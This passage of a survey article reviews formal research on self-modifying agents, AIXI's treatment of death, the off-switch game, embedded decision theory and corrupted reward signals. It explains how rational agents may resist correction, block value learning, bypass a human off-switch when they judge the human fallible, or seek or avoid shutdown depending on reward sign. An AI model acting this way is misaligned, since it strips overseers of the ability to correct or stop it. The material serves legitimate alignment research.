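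Omohundro also expects such systems to write their goals explicitly as utility functions. A goal buried in complicated code could get lost when the system rewrites itself. A system whose preferences do not fit any utility function can also waste resources by its own standards. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever. A system that examines its own design would find such weaknesses and have a reason to remove them.

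Philosophers now treat goal preservation as a possible case of instrumental convergence, the idea that certain intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives the example of an agent that wants only to make paperclips and would by default want to stop others from tampering with that goal.

Omohundro allowed for exceptions. An agent's utility might depend on its own stored utility function, for instance if it valued the time during which that function equals zero. An agent short of memory might delete parts of its utility function it never expects to use. In a conflict, an agent might add a taste for revenge, even when revenge harms itself, and show the new function to its opponent as a deterrent, a case Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman. His 2013 essay adds two bargains. A poor system might accept payment to change its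 goal to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might accept a partly changed goal to escape destruction. In the conflict and the bargains, the agent changes its goal because it expects that refusing would serve its original goal less well.

### A model of an agent that can rewrite itself

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized the argument and looked for the conditions under which it fails. The paper grew out of a workshop in a series connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that worked early on AI alignment. It splits each action into two parts. The first, $\check a_t$, is what the agent does in the world, and the second determines what kind of agent acts at the next step.

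In policy modification, the agent chooses its next policy directly:

$$a_t = (\check a_t, \pi_{t+1})$$

In utility modification, it chooses its next utility function:

$$a_t = (\check a_t, u_{t+1})$$

The agent then takes the action at step $t+1$ that is best according to $u_{t+1}$. It leaves itself unchanged by choosing its current policy or utility function again. Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification here, because a learning program still follows one fixed rule from histories to actions, even if it comes to play a different move in the same position.

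Everitt and colleagues give the agent more power over itself than any real machine would have. It can change itself in any way at any time, and it knows what each change will do. They chose this because an agent that refrains from harmful changes under these conditions would also refrain if it had fewer opportunities.

They also assume modification-independence, meaning that the agent's utility and percepts depend on what it does in the world and not on how it has rewritten itself. This excludes Omohundro's exceptions, because an agent can't value the contents of its own utility function, and nobody in the environment can observe a change and respond by fearing, paying or sparing the agent. The model also has no memory limits. The theorems therefore concern the ordinary cases, in which a new goal matters only through the behaviour it produces.

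Their running example is a chess agent that plays through a text interface. It types moves such as "Knight F3" and receives a description of the board and a reward between 0 and 1. Its original utility function, $u_1$, equals the latest reward. Because of a bug in the interface, typing the command `setAgentUtility("return 1")` replaces the agent's utility function with one that always returns 1.

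### Three ways to value the future

Whether the agent uses the command depends on how it calculates the value of an action. Everitt and colleagues compare three formulas. In each, $h_{1:k}$ is the history of world actions and percepts up to and including step $k$, and $\gamma$ is the geometric discount factor.

A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have chosen by then:

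$$Q^{\text{hedonistic}}(h_{<t}a_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{same}}\!\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{k+1}(h_{1:k})\right]$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}_{\text{same}}$ averages over the futures that would follow if the policy being evaluated kept choosing every action, even after the agent had replaced that policy.

An ignorant agent predicts the future in the same way but scores all of it with its present utility function, $u_t$:

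$$Q^{\text{ignorant}}(h_{<t}a_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{same}}\!\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_{1:k})\right]$$

A realistic agent also scores the future with its present utility function, but predicts that each later action will come from the policy it will really have at that point:

$$Q^{\text{realistic}}(h_{<t}a_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\!\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_{1:k})\right]$$

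| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Policy expected to choose later actions | Attitude to self-modification | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Present or future | Seeks it | Cares only about survival |
| Ignorant | Present | Present | Indifferent | Damages itself |
| Realistic | Present | Future | Avoids harmful changes | Resists correction |

Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by the $u_1$-utility it can actually be expected to collect, given its changes to itself. For this purpose, they assume that $u_1$ captures what the designers want.

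### What the chess agent does

The hedonistic chess agent runs the command. Once its utility function returns 1 at every step, its value is

$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

No policy can have a higher value, because utility is at most 1 at each step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the total is 100, while an agent that played honestly and averaged 0.6 per step would expect 60. The result does not depend on the mistaken prediction in $\mathbb{E}_{\text{same}}$. Everitt and colleagues note that it also holds for a hedonistic agent that correctly predicts which policies it will have. Such an agent predicts that it will stop playing good chess, but the function it uses to score that future no longer depends on chess.

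This is not wireheading, because the agent leaves its reward signal alone. The hedonistic chess agent may receive a reward of 0 in every game from then on, but the reward will no longer matter to it.

Everitt and colleagues worry most that the modified agent will care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score, which could make it hard to stop. They acknowledge that it might instead be indifferent to shutdown, and they leave open the conditions for each outcome. Knowing that the agent's new utility function is constant isn't enough to predict the outcome, because such a function scores every history alike. The agent has a reason to survive only if shutdown would end or reduce the utility it receives.

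Suppose the ignorant chess agent compares playing "Knight F3" with playing the same move and also running the command that changes its utility function. It predicts that its present policy will choose all later moves in either case, so it expects the same games and the same score. The two options therefore have the same value, and the agent may pick either. If it makes the change, its successor will have no reason to win. For the same reason, the agent could also replace itself with a policy that plays at random or damages its own circuits.

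Agents designed as if their actions could not change the agents themselves are typically ignorant in this sense. AIXI is an example, because its formula assumes that AIXI will choose the best action at every later step. Such an agent could therefore damage itself by accident, despite its intelligence.

The realistic chess agent does not run the command. It foresees that a successor with a utility of 1 for every outcome would win fewer games, and it counts those games with $u_1$. More generally, Everitt and colleagues prove that if the initial policy $\pi_1$ is optimal by the realistic formula, then at every history the agent reaches, its current policy $\pi_t$ chooses an action as good as the one $\pi_1$ would have chosen:

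$$Q_1^{\text{realistic}}(h_{<t}\,\pi_t(h_{<t})) = Q_1^{\text{realistic}}(h_{<t}\,\pi_1(h_{<t}))$$

The subscript 1 means that value is measured with the original utility function. For the proof, suppose the agent considers a successor that would act badly after some percept. Keeping $\pi_1$ would be better after that percept and at least as good after every other one. The agent assigns every percept a nonzero probability, so the bad successor has a strictly lower expected value and an optimal agent will not choose it. Since the agent's next policy is then also optimal, the same reasoning applies to that policy's choice of successor, and so on.

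The realistic agent can still change itself in harmless ways, such as by installing a faster program that makes equally good moves. The designers therefore don't have to add a penalty for self-modification to the utility function. Such a penalty would be difficult to write if they wanted it to permit the useful changes and forbid all others.

### How strong the result is

Hibbard had already proved that a similar agent would not modify itself, but he assumed that it changes its policy only for a strict improvement, reasoning that it would otherwise have no reason to make the effort. Without this assumption, his argument shows only that one of the optimal policies leaves itself unchanged. That is also true of the ignorant agent, which has a harmless optimal policy alongside many disastrous ones. Everitt and colleagues let the agent break ties in any way and show that every optimal policy is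 safe.

The theorem's guarantee covers only histories that the agent actually reaches. For example, a chess agent that always opens by moving its king's pawn may adopt a successor that plays badly after other opening moves, because it expects never to make them. This makes no difference as long as the agent's actions go as planned. If a mechanical fault made it play a different opening, the theorem would not rule out bad play.

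Everitt and colleagues concede that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", since they measure performance with the realistic formula itself. The theorem shows that the agent's later selves will also perform well, but it covers only changes to the agent. A realistic chess agent whose utility equals its reward may still alter the chess program so that it gives a reward of 1 for every move. To prevent this, designers need a better utility function or a remedy such as those in the work on wireheading.

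The comparison of the three agents shows that Omohundro's argument depends on two assumptions. The agent must foresee the effects of changing its goals, which the ignorant agent does not, and it must judge a new goal by its current one, which the hedonistic agent does not. A system can fail to meet either condition even if it is an excellent planner.

Philosophers have since disputed whether rationality requires an agent to judge a new goal by the old one. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that it does not. They argue that an agent that gives up a goal never fails to pursue a goal it has at the time, because it has the goal before the change and not afterwards. One critic replied with the example of Marian, who needs two days to paint a wall blue and will lose that goal overnight unless she presses a button. If she doesn't press it,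 the critic argued, she acts irrationally on the first day, because keeping the goal is necessary to achieve it. Defenders of the argument answer that it doesn't matter if a goal fails in a future where the agent no longer has it.

Participants in a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong related the dispute to the difference between scoring the future with present values and scoring it with future ones. One pointed out that an agent that used its future values would want to give itself very easy goals at once, as the hedonistic agent does. The author who replied denied that the paper was about hedonistic agents, and said the claim was that an agent would not be irrational if it changed its goal, not that it would do so. The author also accepted that an AI might preserve its goals for other reasons, such as how people had built it.

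This objection doesn't affect the theorems, because they state what an agent with a given formula will do. But it weakens Omohundro's claim that almost any advanced system will protect its goals, because that claim also needs a reason to expect such systems to be realistic.

### The price: resistance to correction

The realistic agent protects $u_1$ whether or not $u_1$ is what people want. Suppose the designers of a chess agent reward it for winning, then discover that it wins by intimidating its opponents and want to add a clause against intimidation. The agent evaluates this change with the old utility function, which has no such clause, and concludes that the change would make it win fewer games. It then has a reason to prevent the change.

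An agent that accepts correction from its designers is corrigible, a term Soares and colleagues used in a 2015 paper on the problem. Everitt and colleagues state that the realistic agent will resist correction. Their theorem does not cover this, because their formal model contains no designer, but it follows from the same comparison of present and future value. The ignorant agent has no motive to resist, because it does not expect a change in its utility function to affect its behaviour. For the same reason, it has no motive to avoid damaging itself, so making an agent ignorant is not enough to make it safe.

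A realistic agent may also stop itself from learning what people value. For example, a household robot might start with a rough utility function that it is supposed to replace with a better one as it watches its owners. Judged by the rough function, its later behaviour will be worse, so the robot has a reason to modify itself so that it does not learn. This problem arises when learning replaces the utility function. Dewey's value-learning agent avoids it because the rule for learning is part of a fixed criterion, under which the agent judges its plans by the beliefs about value that it will later hold.

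Self-modification can undermine exploration in the same way. An agent that always takes the action with the highest expected value may try too few alternatives to discover that its beliefs about the world are wrong. Designers can make it take a random action occasionally, or have it act for a while as if one randomly chosen hypothesis were true. Both methods usually lower the agent's expected utility, so a realistic agent may remove the exploration rule from its own code, even though the rule would have helped it in the long run.

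### When the agent is only approximately rational

The theorem about realistic agents requires perfect optimisation, which no real machine will achieve. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) used the same model to test whether an almost perfectly rational agent would also be almost perfectly safe. They calculated how much value a self-modifying agent might lose through four kinds of imperfection.

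The losses in the table are worst cases, measured from step $t$ onwards. The examples use a discount factor of 0.99, so an agent can collect at most 100.

| Imperfection | Greatest possible loss | Example | Does the loss grow over time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's choices fall short of the best expected total by up to $\epsilon$ | $\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}}, \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$ | With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the limit rises from 0.1 at the start to 100 after about 690 steps | Yes, exponentially |
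| Its utility function is wrong by up to $\epsilon$ at each step | $\frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$ | With $\epsilon = 0.01$, up to 2 | No |
| Its probabilities for the next percept are wrong by up to $\epsilon$ | $\frac{2}{1-\gamma} - \frac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon)}$ | With $\epsilon = 0.01$, up to about 99 | No |
| It uses a discount factor $\gamma$ that is lower than the correct one, $\gamma^*$ | About $\frac{2(\gamma^*)^k - 1}{1-\gamma^*}$, where $\gamma^k = \frac{1}{2}$ | With 0.9 in place of 0.99, up to about 87 | No |

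Only imperfect optimisation gets worse through self-modification. Because of discounting, a loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ counts as only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at the first step, so an agent that may fall short by $\epsilon$ at the start may fall short by as much as $\epsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$ at step $t$.

Tětek and colleagues show with a simple construction that this can happen. An agent earns 1 at each step for a correct action and 0 for a wrong one. The agent replaces each policy with another, and the policies act correctly until a certain step, after which all later ones act wrongly forever. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a permitted error of $\epsilon = 0.1$, the agent can act perfectly for 688 steps and then earn nothing from then on. Discounted to the first step, the total loss is less than 0.1, so the initial choice was within the permitted error. Heavier discounting allows the collapse to come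 sooner, after about 66 steps when $\gamma = 0.9$ and the initial error is again a thousandth of the maximum.

The formula limits only the average loss over possible histories, so an agent can do much worse in rare cases. With the same $\epsilon$ of 0.1 and $\gamma$ of 0.99, it could adopt a successor that fails completely after a first percept that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring, because the expected loss would still be within the permitted error.

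An agent that optimises perfectly but has faulty knowledge does not deteriorate in this way. It makes only changes that look harmless according to its own beliefs and values, so it never drifts further from them. If those are nearly right, the agent's errors stay within a fixed limit, though that limit can be large. In one of the paper's examples, the agent earns utility only until a bad percept occurs, and it wrongly believes that two actions are equally risky. If its probabilities are off by just one percentage point, it can lose about two-thirds of the attainable value, and it would lose as much if it couldn't modify itself.

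The contrast between self-modifying agents and agents with fixed policies depends on how one defines approximate rationality. Tětek and colleagues describe an approximate optimiser as one that comes within $\epsilon$ of the best in any situation it could get into. An agent with a fixed policy that meets this standard never deteriorates, but a self-modifying agent is sure to meet it only at the start, because a later policy may be worse. However, a fixed policy can also depend on the number of steps that have passed, so if it had to meet the standard only at the first step, it too could act perfectly 688 times and then stop. The danger therefore comes from checking an agent's quality once and discounting what happens later. Self-modification is one way an agent can pass such a check and then decline.

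When $\epsilon$ is zero, the possible loss is zero at every step, which gives a shorter proof of the result for perfectly rational agents. Tětek and colleagues say that this result holds only with probability 1 and that a counterexample to the original version, which covers every sequence of percepts, is easy to construct. Such a counterexample would need a percept that the agent considers impossible, but Everitt and colleagues exclude such percepts by assumption.

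How much the exponential loss matters depends on why the agent discounts the future. If people really care less about the distant future, the agent has lost at most $\epsilon$ of what matters to them. If designers introduced the discount only to make planning easier, they may get an agent that serves them well at first and later abandons their goals. Tětek and colleagues stress that their bounds describe the worst case and that real agents need not do this badly. They also ask whether agents that reasoned explicitly about their own fallibility, which theirs do not, would be more reluctant to modify themselves.

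The model also leaves out any human who could notice the decline and repair the agent. Tětek and colleagues see their result as another argument for corrigibility research. An imperfect optimiser may need correction long after its designers first tested it, but the more closely it follows the realistic formula, the stronger its reason to resist correction.

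## Death, shutdown and agents that are part of their world

Designers usually have to switch off a faulty agent before they can correct it. An agent that protects its goals has a reason to prevent this, but only if it understands that shutdown would end its work. AIXI's formula does not explicitly refer to the agent's death. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) showed that AIXI can still represent its death, through a feature of its predictions that had seemed to be a technicality.

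### Missing probability as a chance of death

AIXI's candidate environments are computer programs, and some programs stop producing output at some point, for instance because they enter an endless loop. No algorithm can identify all such programs in advance, so AIXI has to keep them among its candidates. A candidate of this kind may give the possible next percepts probabilities that add up to less than 1. Mathematicians call such an incomplete distribution a semimeasure. The shortfall is

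$$L_\nu(h_{<t}a_t) = 1 - \sum_{e_t} \nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$$

Suppose an environment can return one of two percepts after an action, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3. These sum to 0.9, and Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as a 10% chance that the agent dies at this step. A policy specifies an action only after a percept arrives, so an agent that receives no percept never acts again.

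They proved that this is equivalent to a more familiar model of death, in which the same environment has an added death state. The agent enters this state with the missing probability and can never leave, and every reward there is 0. Every policy has the same value in both models, because the added futures contribute only zeros to the sum of rewards. An agent that maximises value therefore treats death as an endless series of zero rewards, even though nobody specified a reward for death.

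This hidden zero has an odd consequence. Designers can normally add the same number to every reward without changing which policy is best, but here the value of death stays at 0 while everything else moves. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe an environment with two actions. The safe action brings a reward of 1. The risky one brings a reward of 2, but each time there is a chance of 1/2 that the agent dies before the reward arrives. The discount at step $t$ is $2^{-t}$, so always playing safe is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 1. An agent that always takes the risk collects its reward at step $t$ with probability $2^{-t}$, which gives

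$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2 \cdot 2^{-t} \cdot 2^{-t} = \frac{2}{3}$$

The table adds the option of dying at once and shows what happens if the designers subtract 3 from every reward.

| Policy | Original rewards | 3 subtracted from each reward | 3 subtracted, and death also counts as −3 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Always risky | 2/3 | −1/3 | −7/3 |
| Immediate death | 0 | 0 | −3 |

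With the original rewards, the agent avoids dying. The subtraction reverses its preferences, so it dies as soon as it can. Designers can prevent this reversal by adding an explicit death state and shifting its reward along with the others, as in the last column.

Martin and colleagues proved how an agent that knows its environment behaves in two extreme cases. If no reward is negative, and some available action has a value above 0, the agent never takes an action that is certain to kill it at once. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Shifting the usual reward scale of 0 to 1 down to −1 to 0 changes death from the worst outcome for the agent to the best.

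They tentatively suggest using this as a tripwire. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was able to, before it became dangerously intelligent, and nobody would have to define in advance what should trigger the shutdown. They warn that a suicidal agent is itself a hazard and would need a relatively safe way to destroy itself. The scheme assumes that the agent learns how to shut itself down before it learns to do serious harm.

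An agent that does not know its environment has to estimate its chance of death, and survival distorts the estimate. Every risky environment $\mu$ has a safe counterpart, which gives percepts the same relative probabilities but scales them up to sum to 1. Each time the agent survives a step that carried some risk under $\mu$, its belief shifts from $\mu$ towards the safe counterpart.

Suppose the true risk is 10% per step and the agent starts with equal belief in the two environments. After 10 steps, the odds in favour of the risky one have fallen to $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35 to 1. After 50 steps they are about 0.005 to 1. The agent is then 99.5% sure that it is in the safe environment, but its chance of dying at the next step is still 10%. It cannot correct this belief, because the only event that would disprove it is its own death, after which it can no longer learn.

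Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI's estimate of its chance of death, along the course of action it actually takes, tends to 0 even if the true environment is risky. If the risk is constant, the agent will almost certainly die long before it reaches that limit, so the overconfidence that builds up on the way matters more. AIXI becomes overconfident only about risks that it has taken and survived. If it can either walk on safely or jump off a cliff, and never jumps, it gets no evidence about the cliff and can go on believing that a jump would kill it.

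### The off-switch game

Choosing the sign of the rewards gives designers an agent that avoids shutdown or one that seeks it, but they would rather have one that leaves the decision to them. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues studied this possibility in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). A robot is considering an action that would have utility $U_a$ for a human. The human knows $U_a$, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

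- It can act at once and bypass the human, for a utility of $U_a$.
- It can switch itself off, for a utility of 0.
- It can wait, and let the human either approve the action or switch the robot off.

A rational human approves the action if $U_a$ is positive and switches the robot off if it is negative. Waiting is then worth the average of $\max(U_a, 0)$, which is never less than the value of either alternative. If the robot sees a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10, the expected utility is 2 for acting and 6 for waiting. The advantage comes from the robot's uncertainty, so a robot that was already sure the action was good would gain nothing by waiting.

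Humans also make mistakes. The original analysis assumed that the robot's beliefs follow a normal distribution and that the human errs less often when more is at stake. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, a paper whose authors include Catt, Everitt and Hutter, dropped both assumptions. They represented a fallible human as a rational one who sometimes has the opposite utility function, which allowed them to apply standard game theory. They found that the robot's choice depends on only five numbers:

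- $p$, the probability that the action is good
- $g$, the average gain if it is good
- $l$, the average loss if it is bad
- $r_+$, the probability that the human approves a good action
- $r_-$, the probability that the human blocks a bad one

The expected utilities are

$$\text{act: } \; p\,g - (1-p)\,l \qquad\qquad \text{wait: } \; p\,r_+\,g - (1-p)(1-r_-)\,l$$

Acting is therefore better than waiting if

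$$p\,(1-r_+)\,g > (1-p)\,r_-\,l$$

The left side is the benefit the human would wrongly prevent, and the right side is the harm the human would rightly prevent. (The paper's theorem and corollary each contain a misprinted term, but its proof has the correct value for waiting, from which this condition follows.)

| Chance that the action is good | Gain if good | Loss if bad | Human error rate | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Robot's choice |
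|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 10 | 0% | 2 | 6 | Wait |
| 60% | 10 | 10 | 10% | 2 | 5 | Wait |
| 60% | 10 | 10 | 50% | 2 | 1 | Act |
| 95% | 10 | 10 | 10% | 9 | 8.5 | Act |
| 95% | 10 | 200 | 10% | −0.5 | 7.55 | Wait |

When gains and losses are equal, a robot that thinks its action is probably good bypasses the human if the human's error rate exceeds the robot's own chance of being wrong. So as a robot gets better at predicting what people want, it has less reason to let them switch it off. The robot also estimates all five numbers itself, so if it is wrongly confident in its plan or underestimates its supervisor, it will bypass the human when shutdown is most needed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out the opposite risk, that a very uncertain robot asks so often that it is of little use.

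An AI may not defer even to a perfectly rational human if each knows something the other does not. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The person knows which of two versions of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version its code was written for. Running the newer code on the older system would crash the computer. The best joint strategy can have the assistant sometimes act without asking, even though both want the same outcome.

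### The anvil objection

In the off-switch game, the robot knows it has a switch and what the switch does. AIXI would have to learn this, and critics have argued that it can't. *Anvil Problem*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, credits the objection to Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. He predicted that AIXI and its computable version AIXI*tl* would "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens". In his view, they cannot represent the possibility that an outside event could change their own computations.

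Bensinger's *The Problem with AIXI* (2014), posted on LessWrong, developed the objection as a dialogue with an invented defender of AIXI. The defender first proposes giving AIXI a sensor to scan its own transistors. Bensinger replies that AIXI would learn to predict the sensor's readings but would still expect all its future actions to come from its usual calculation, as its formula assumes.

The defender then suggests training. A supervisor could punish AIXI a little whenever it approached a cliff, until it learned to stay away. *The Problem with AIXI* gives three reasons why this may fail:

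- AIXI would learn what its supervisors consider deadly, which may leave out unfamiliar dangers.
- It would learn to fear small, temporary punishments and might still suspect a large reward at the bottom of the cliff.
- It would notice that the punishments come from a person with a button, and might expect none when that person is away.

Finally, the defender proposes adding programs that halt, so that AIXI can predict the end of its experience. Bensinger answers that a program with a special rule for halting is longer than one that matches the same observations and continues, so it starts with less weight. AIXI would have seen no evidence to offset that disadvantage before the anvil fell.

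The work on missing probability weakens part of this argument. AIXI's candidate environments already include ones that end, and if AIXI believes that an action will end its percepts, it gives the rest of that future a value of 0. But the same work supports Bensinger's doubt about probabilities, because an agent like AIXI gives a risk a lower probability after surviving it. Missing probability also can represent only an environment that stops sending percepts, not one that damages the agent's reasoning.

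Whether AIXI would drop the anvil depends on its experience and its prior, so the objection does not prove that it would. One commenter on the essay imagined a single AIXI running on machines in several places. It could destroy one machine, find that it no longer received data or had any effect there, and draw conclusions about the rest. Another wrote that his children would have maimed or killed themselves by this kind of mistake if their parents had not watched over them. Bensinger conceded in the discussion that if AIXI eventually arrived at a conception of death, the criticism would be "very wrong". He wanted to replace AIXI's candidates with hypotheses about whole universes that contain the agent, along with rules linking its physical states to its experiences, but he had no formal version.

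### How an embedded agent should decide

An embedded agent is one that is part of the world it acts on. For such an agent, even the meaning of "the best action" is in dispute, because its actions are also evidence about the world that produced them. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, represent this with a hidden state $s$ that influences both the agent's action $a$ and the percept $e$ that follows. Philosophers disagree about whether the agent should use its own action as evidence about $s$. Evidential decision theory says that it should, and causal decision theory says that it should not:

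$$\text{evidential: } \sum_s P(e \mid s,a)\,P(s \mid a) \qquad\qquad \text{causal: } \sum_s P(e \mid s,a)\,P(s)$$

The standard example is Newcomb's problem. The agent may take only an opaque box, or take both it and a transparent box containing \$1,000. A reliable predictor has already put \$1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an evidential agent expects \$990,000 from the opaque box alone and \$11,000 from both. A causal agent holds the same belief about the opaque box's contents whichever choice it considers. If it thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty, it expects \$500,000 from the opaque box alone and \$501,000 from both, so it takes both. The problem is less artificial for a machine than for a person, because someone with the machine's source code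 may be able to predict it very well.

In another case, a parasite makes people fond of cats, and the agent can pet a kitten. An evidential agent refuses because petting would be a sign of infection, while a causal agent pets the kitten because petting it does not cause the infection.

Earlier work had covered single decisions. Everitt and colleagues extended causal and evidential decision theory to agents that act repeatedly, and found that the evidential theory then has two versions. An action-evidential agent treats only its next action as evidence, while a policy-evidential agent treats its whole plan as evidence. The causal theory has only one version, because a causal agent learns nothing about the hidden state from what it intends to do.

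| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | One box | Both boxes |
| Newcomb, with a chance to buy a contract that penalises taking both | No contract, one box | No contract, one box | Contract, one box |
| Newcomb, with a chance to look into the opaque box first | Doesn't look, one box | Doesn't look, one box | Indifferent to looking, both boxes |
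| Kitten and parasite | Doesn't pet | Doesn't pet | Pets |
| The same, with a chance to see a doctor first | Doctor, doesn't pet | No doctor, doesn't pet | Doctor, pets |

The contract costs \$300,000. The causal agent buys it if it can do so before the prediction, because the contract changes what the predictor will expect. The policy-evidential agent skips the doctor because it knows it would refuse to pet a kitten and takes this as a sign that it is healthy.

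Everitt and colleagues judge a theory by whether its agent ends up with the most utility, and none of the three theories does best in every case. They also acknowledge that none of them fully treats the agent as part of its world. For example, if an agent plays a game against a copy of its own program, the copy must logically make the same choice, but a causal diagram has no arrow for this connection.

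### Which failures researchers have proved

Critics had usually assumed, without proof, that a simple embedded version of AIXI would fail. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) examined the most direct version, joint AIXI, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Ordinary AIXI predicts percepts and takes its actions as given, whereas joint AIXI treats actions and percepts as one sequence and looks for programs that explain all of it.

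Wyeth and Hutter studied joint AIXI in a trivial environment where each percept repeats the last action. They proved that for some action sequences, joint AIXI never reliably learns this rule, and the probability it gives to the full correct percept sequence tends to 0. Ordinary AIXI gives the copying rule a fixed weight at the start, so its probability for the correct percepts never falls below that weight. In joint AIXI, a hypothesis also gains weight by predicting the actions well, even if it predicts the percepts badly.

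The cause is again missing probability. If joint AIXI's predictions are rescaled at every step to add up to 1, it eventually learns to predict any deterministic environment it could face, whatever the actions. Whether this extends to environments that involve chance is unknown, but Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely.

The proof of failure assumes that an adversary picks the actions. Joint AIXI would pick its own and may never produce the harmful sequences, so it could still behave well. The theorem also concerns prediction and does not show that any agent would destroy its hardware. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points to another weakness: joint AIXI's own behaviour is probably too hard to compute to be among its hypotheses, so they may not include the sequence it tries to learn.

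MIRI researchers had already built a version without this weakness. Their reflective AIXI considers environments with access to an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. With the oracle, the agent is no harder to compute than its candidate environments, so a world that contains the agent can be one of them. Wyeth and Hutter call this approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated. Its main limitation is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would reason about improving itself. They also discuss Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023. This agent is uncertain about its own policy and learns to predict its own actions. Orseau and Ring went furthest in 2012 by describing an agent that is only a set of bits in the environment's memory, but Wyeth and Hutter doubt that we can learn much about intelligence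 from a theory with so few assumptions.

### Ignorance instead of death

In their other 2025 paper, Wyeth and Hutter question whether missing probability means death at all. A program that stops making predictions may just be a poor predictor, and they know of no strong argument that its silence tends to coincide with the agent's destruction. They propose to read the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. The agent then considers every complete probability distribution $p$ that shares out the missing amount in some way among the possible futures, and values a policy by the worst of them:

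$$V = \min_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_p[u]$$

Here $u$ is the utility of a whole history. If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the worst future is an endless series of zeros, so the formula gives the same value as the death model. The two differ if 0 is not a possible reward. In the environment with the safe and the risky action, the lowest possible reward is 1, so the agent assumes that it will receive at least 1 at every step after its predictions run out. The risky policy is then worth 4/3 instead of 2/3, which is more than the 1 it can get by playing safe, so the agent takes the risk even if the missing probability means death.

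However, lowering every reward by the same amount no longer turns a self-preserving agent suicidal. Subtracting 3 from every reward also subtracts 3 from the worst case, so all values fall equally and the agent's preferences stay the same.

Wyeth and Hutter use this approach to extend AIXI from rewards to a wide class of utility functions. They prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that events in the very distant future make very little difference. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. For example, if an agent can press a button once and receives $1 - 1/t$ for pressing it at step $t$, waiting one more step is always better. For suitable utility functions, a program can also approximate the worst-case value from below. This is not generally possible under the death model when rewards can be negative.

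They concede that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst. An agent could instead rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, which amounts to ignoring the programs that have stopped producing output. Such an agent would assign zero probability to its own death, unless one of the remaining programs predicted it as an ordinary percept.

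## Corrupt reward: learning when the signal cannot be trusted

A reward signal can be wrong even if nobody has tampered with it. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. A robot that learns from this signal will keep going back to the shower.

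A reward is corrupt if the agent observes a value that differs from the true one, whatever the cause. The definition covers broken sensors, deliberate wireheading and misspecified rewards such as the score in CoastRunners. It also covers an agent that misreads a person's behaviour and so mistakes what the person wants.

Corruption is harder to deal with than noise. If a sensor's errors are random, the average of many readings approaches the truth. The shower sensor errs in the same direction every time, so more readings only make the robot more confident in the wrong answer.

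### A model with two rewards

The model is a Markov decision process, a simpler setting than AIXI's. There are finitely many states, the agent always knows which one it is in, and the next state depends only on the present state and action. Each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1. A corruption function $C_s$ turns it into the reward that the agent observes:

$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$$

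In the shower, $C_s$ turns every value into 1. In a state with a working sensor, it leaves the reward unchanged.

The agent sees only $\hat R$, but Everitt and colleagues judge it by $\dot R$. Let $G_t(\mu, \pi)$ be the true reward that policy $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$ over $t$ steps. The policy's regret is the amount by which it falls short of the best policy for that environment:

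$$\text{Reg}(\mu,\pi,t) = \max_{\pi'} G_t(\mu,\pi') - G_t(\mu,\pi)$$

The agent knows the class $\mathcal M$ of possible environments, but not which one it is in. Its worst-case regret, $\text{Reg}(\mathcal M,\pi,t)$, is its largest regret over all environments in that class.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Suppose the robot can move freely between the shower and the kitchen. It observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. Two explanations fit these observations equally well.

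| Explanation | True reward in the shower | True reward in the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor is accurate | 1 | 0 |
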